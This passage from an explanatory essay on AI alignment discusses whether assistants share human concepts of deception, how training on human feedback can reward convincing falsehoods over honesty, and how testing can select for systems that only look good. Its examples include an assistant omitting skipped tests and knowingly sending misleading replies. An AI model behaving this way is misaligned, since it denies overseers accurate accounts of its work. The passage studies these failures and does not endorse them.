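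Developers can supplement a single word with an instruction that the assistant must mention skipped tests, and with examples of misleading replies that contain no false statement. Users can ask follow-up questions. Rane and colleagues stress in their 2024 paper that people, too, often have different notions of words like "love" and "democracy" and work out the differences in conversation. But the assistant may also interpret the words in a clarification differently than people do. An instruction to mention everything relevant depends on what the assistant counts as relevant, and users can only ask about an omission if they suspect one.

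### Knowing a concept and acting on it

The assistant might also recognise that its reply is deceptive and send it anyway. Closer agreement with people about what counts as deceptive would not prevent this, and a test of that agreement would not detect it.

Wentworth distinguishes learning values from pointing to them. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so their values would be in it somewhere. But nobody could use those values as a goal for an AI system without first finding them in the simulation. They would be easier to find in a neural network that represented them simply. Researchers have found directions inside models that correspond to emotions and to Schwartz's ten values. But learning to predict does not by itself make a model pursue the values it represents.

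Training on human feedback is supposed to supply the motive, but the feedback records what raters approve of, which is not quite the same as what is good for them. Suppose raters judge 1,000 replies, and their approval matches honesty in all but ten cases, where they approve of a reply that is convincing but false. A system that learns to seek approval fits all 1,000 judgments, while one that learns to be honest fits only 990, so training favours the wrong motive.

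Wentworth's hope depends on noise in the ratings. If raters also make 50 random mistakes, approval fits about 950 judgments and honesty about 940, and the ten cases that distinguish them are harder to detect. The system may then learn honesty because it already has a simple representation of it. This requires data accurate enough to favour honesty over unrelated concepts but noisy enough to hide the raters' weakness for convincing falsehoods. Wentworth concedes that no such middle ground may exist. A million judgments would include about 10,000 distinguishing cases instead of ten, so collecting more feedback of the same kind could make the problem worse.

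Developers can test the results and keep the systems that seem to behave well, but this also favours systems that only look good to the testers. Wentworth thinks this kind of deception is the most likely way for the plan to fail, and adds that it need not be intentional.

In an experiment by Wynn and colleagues, chat models were told to choose the action with the highest reward, and the rewards followed people's moral ratings. A model that cared only about the reward would therefore have made the same choices as one that cared about morality. To tell the two apart, researchers could reward the actions that people condemn and see which models still refuse to choose them.
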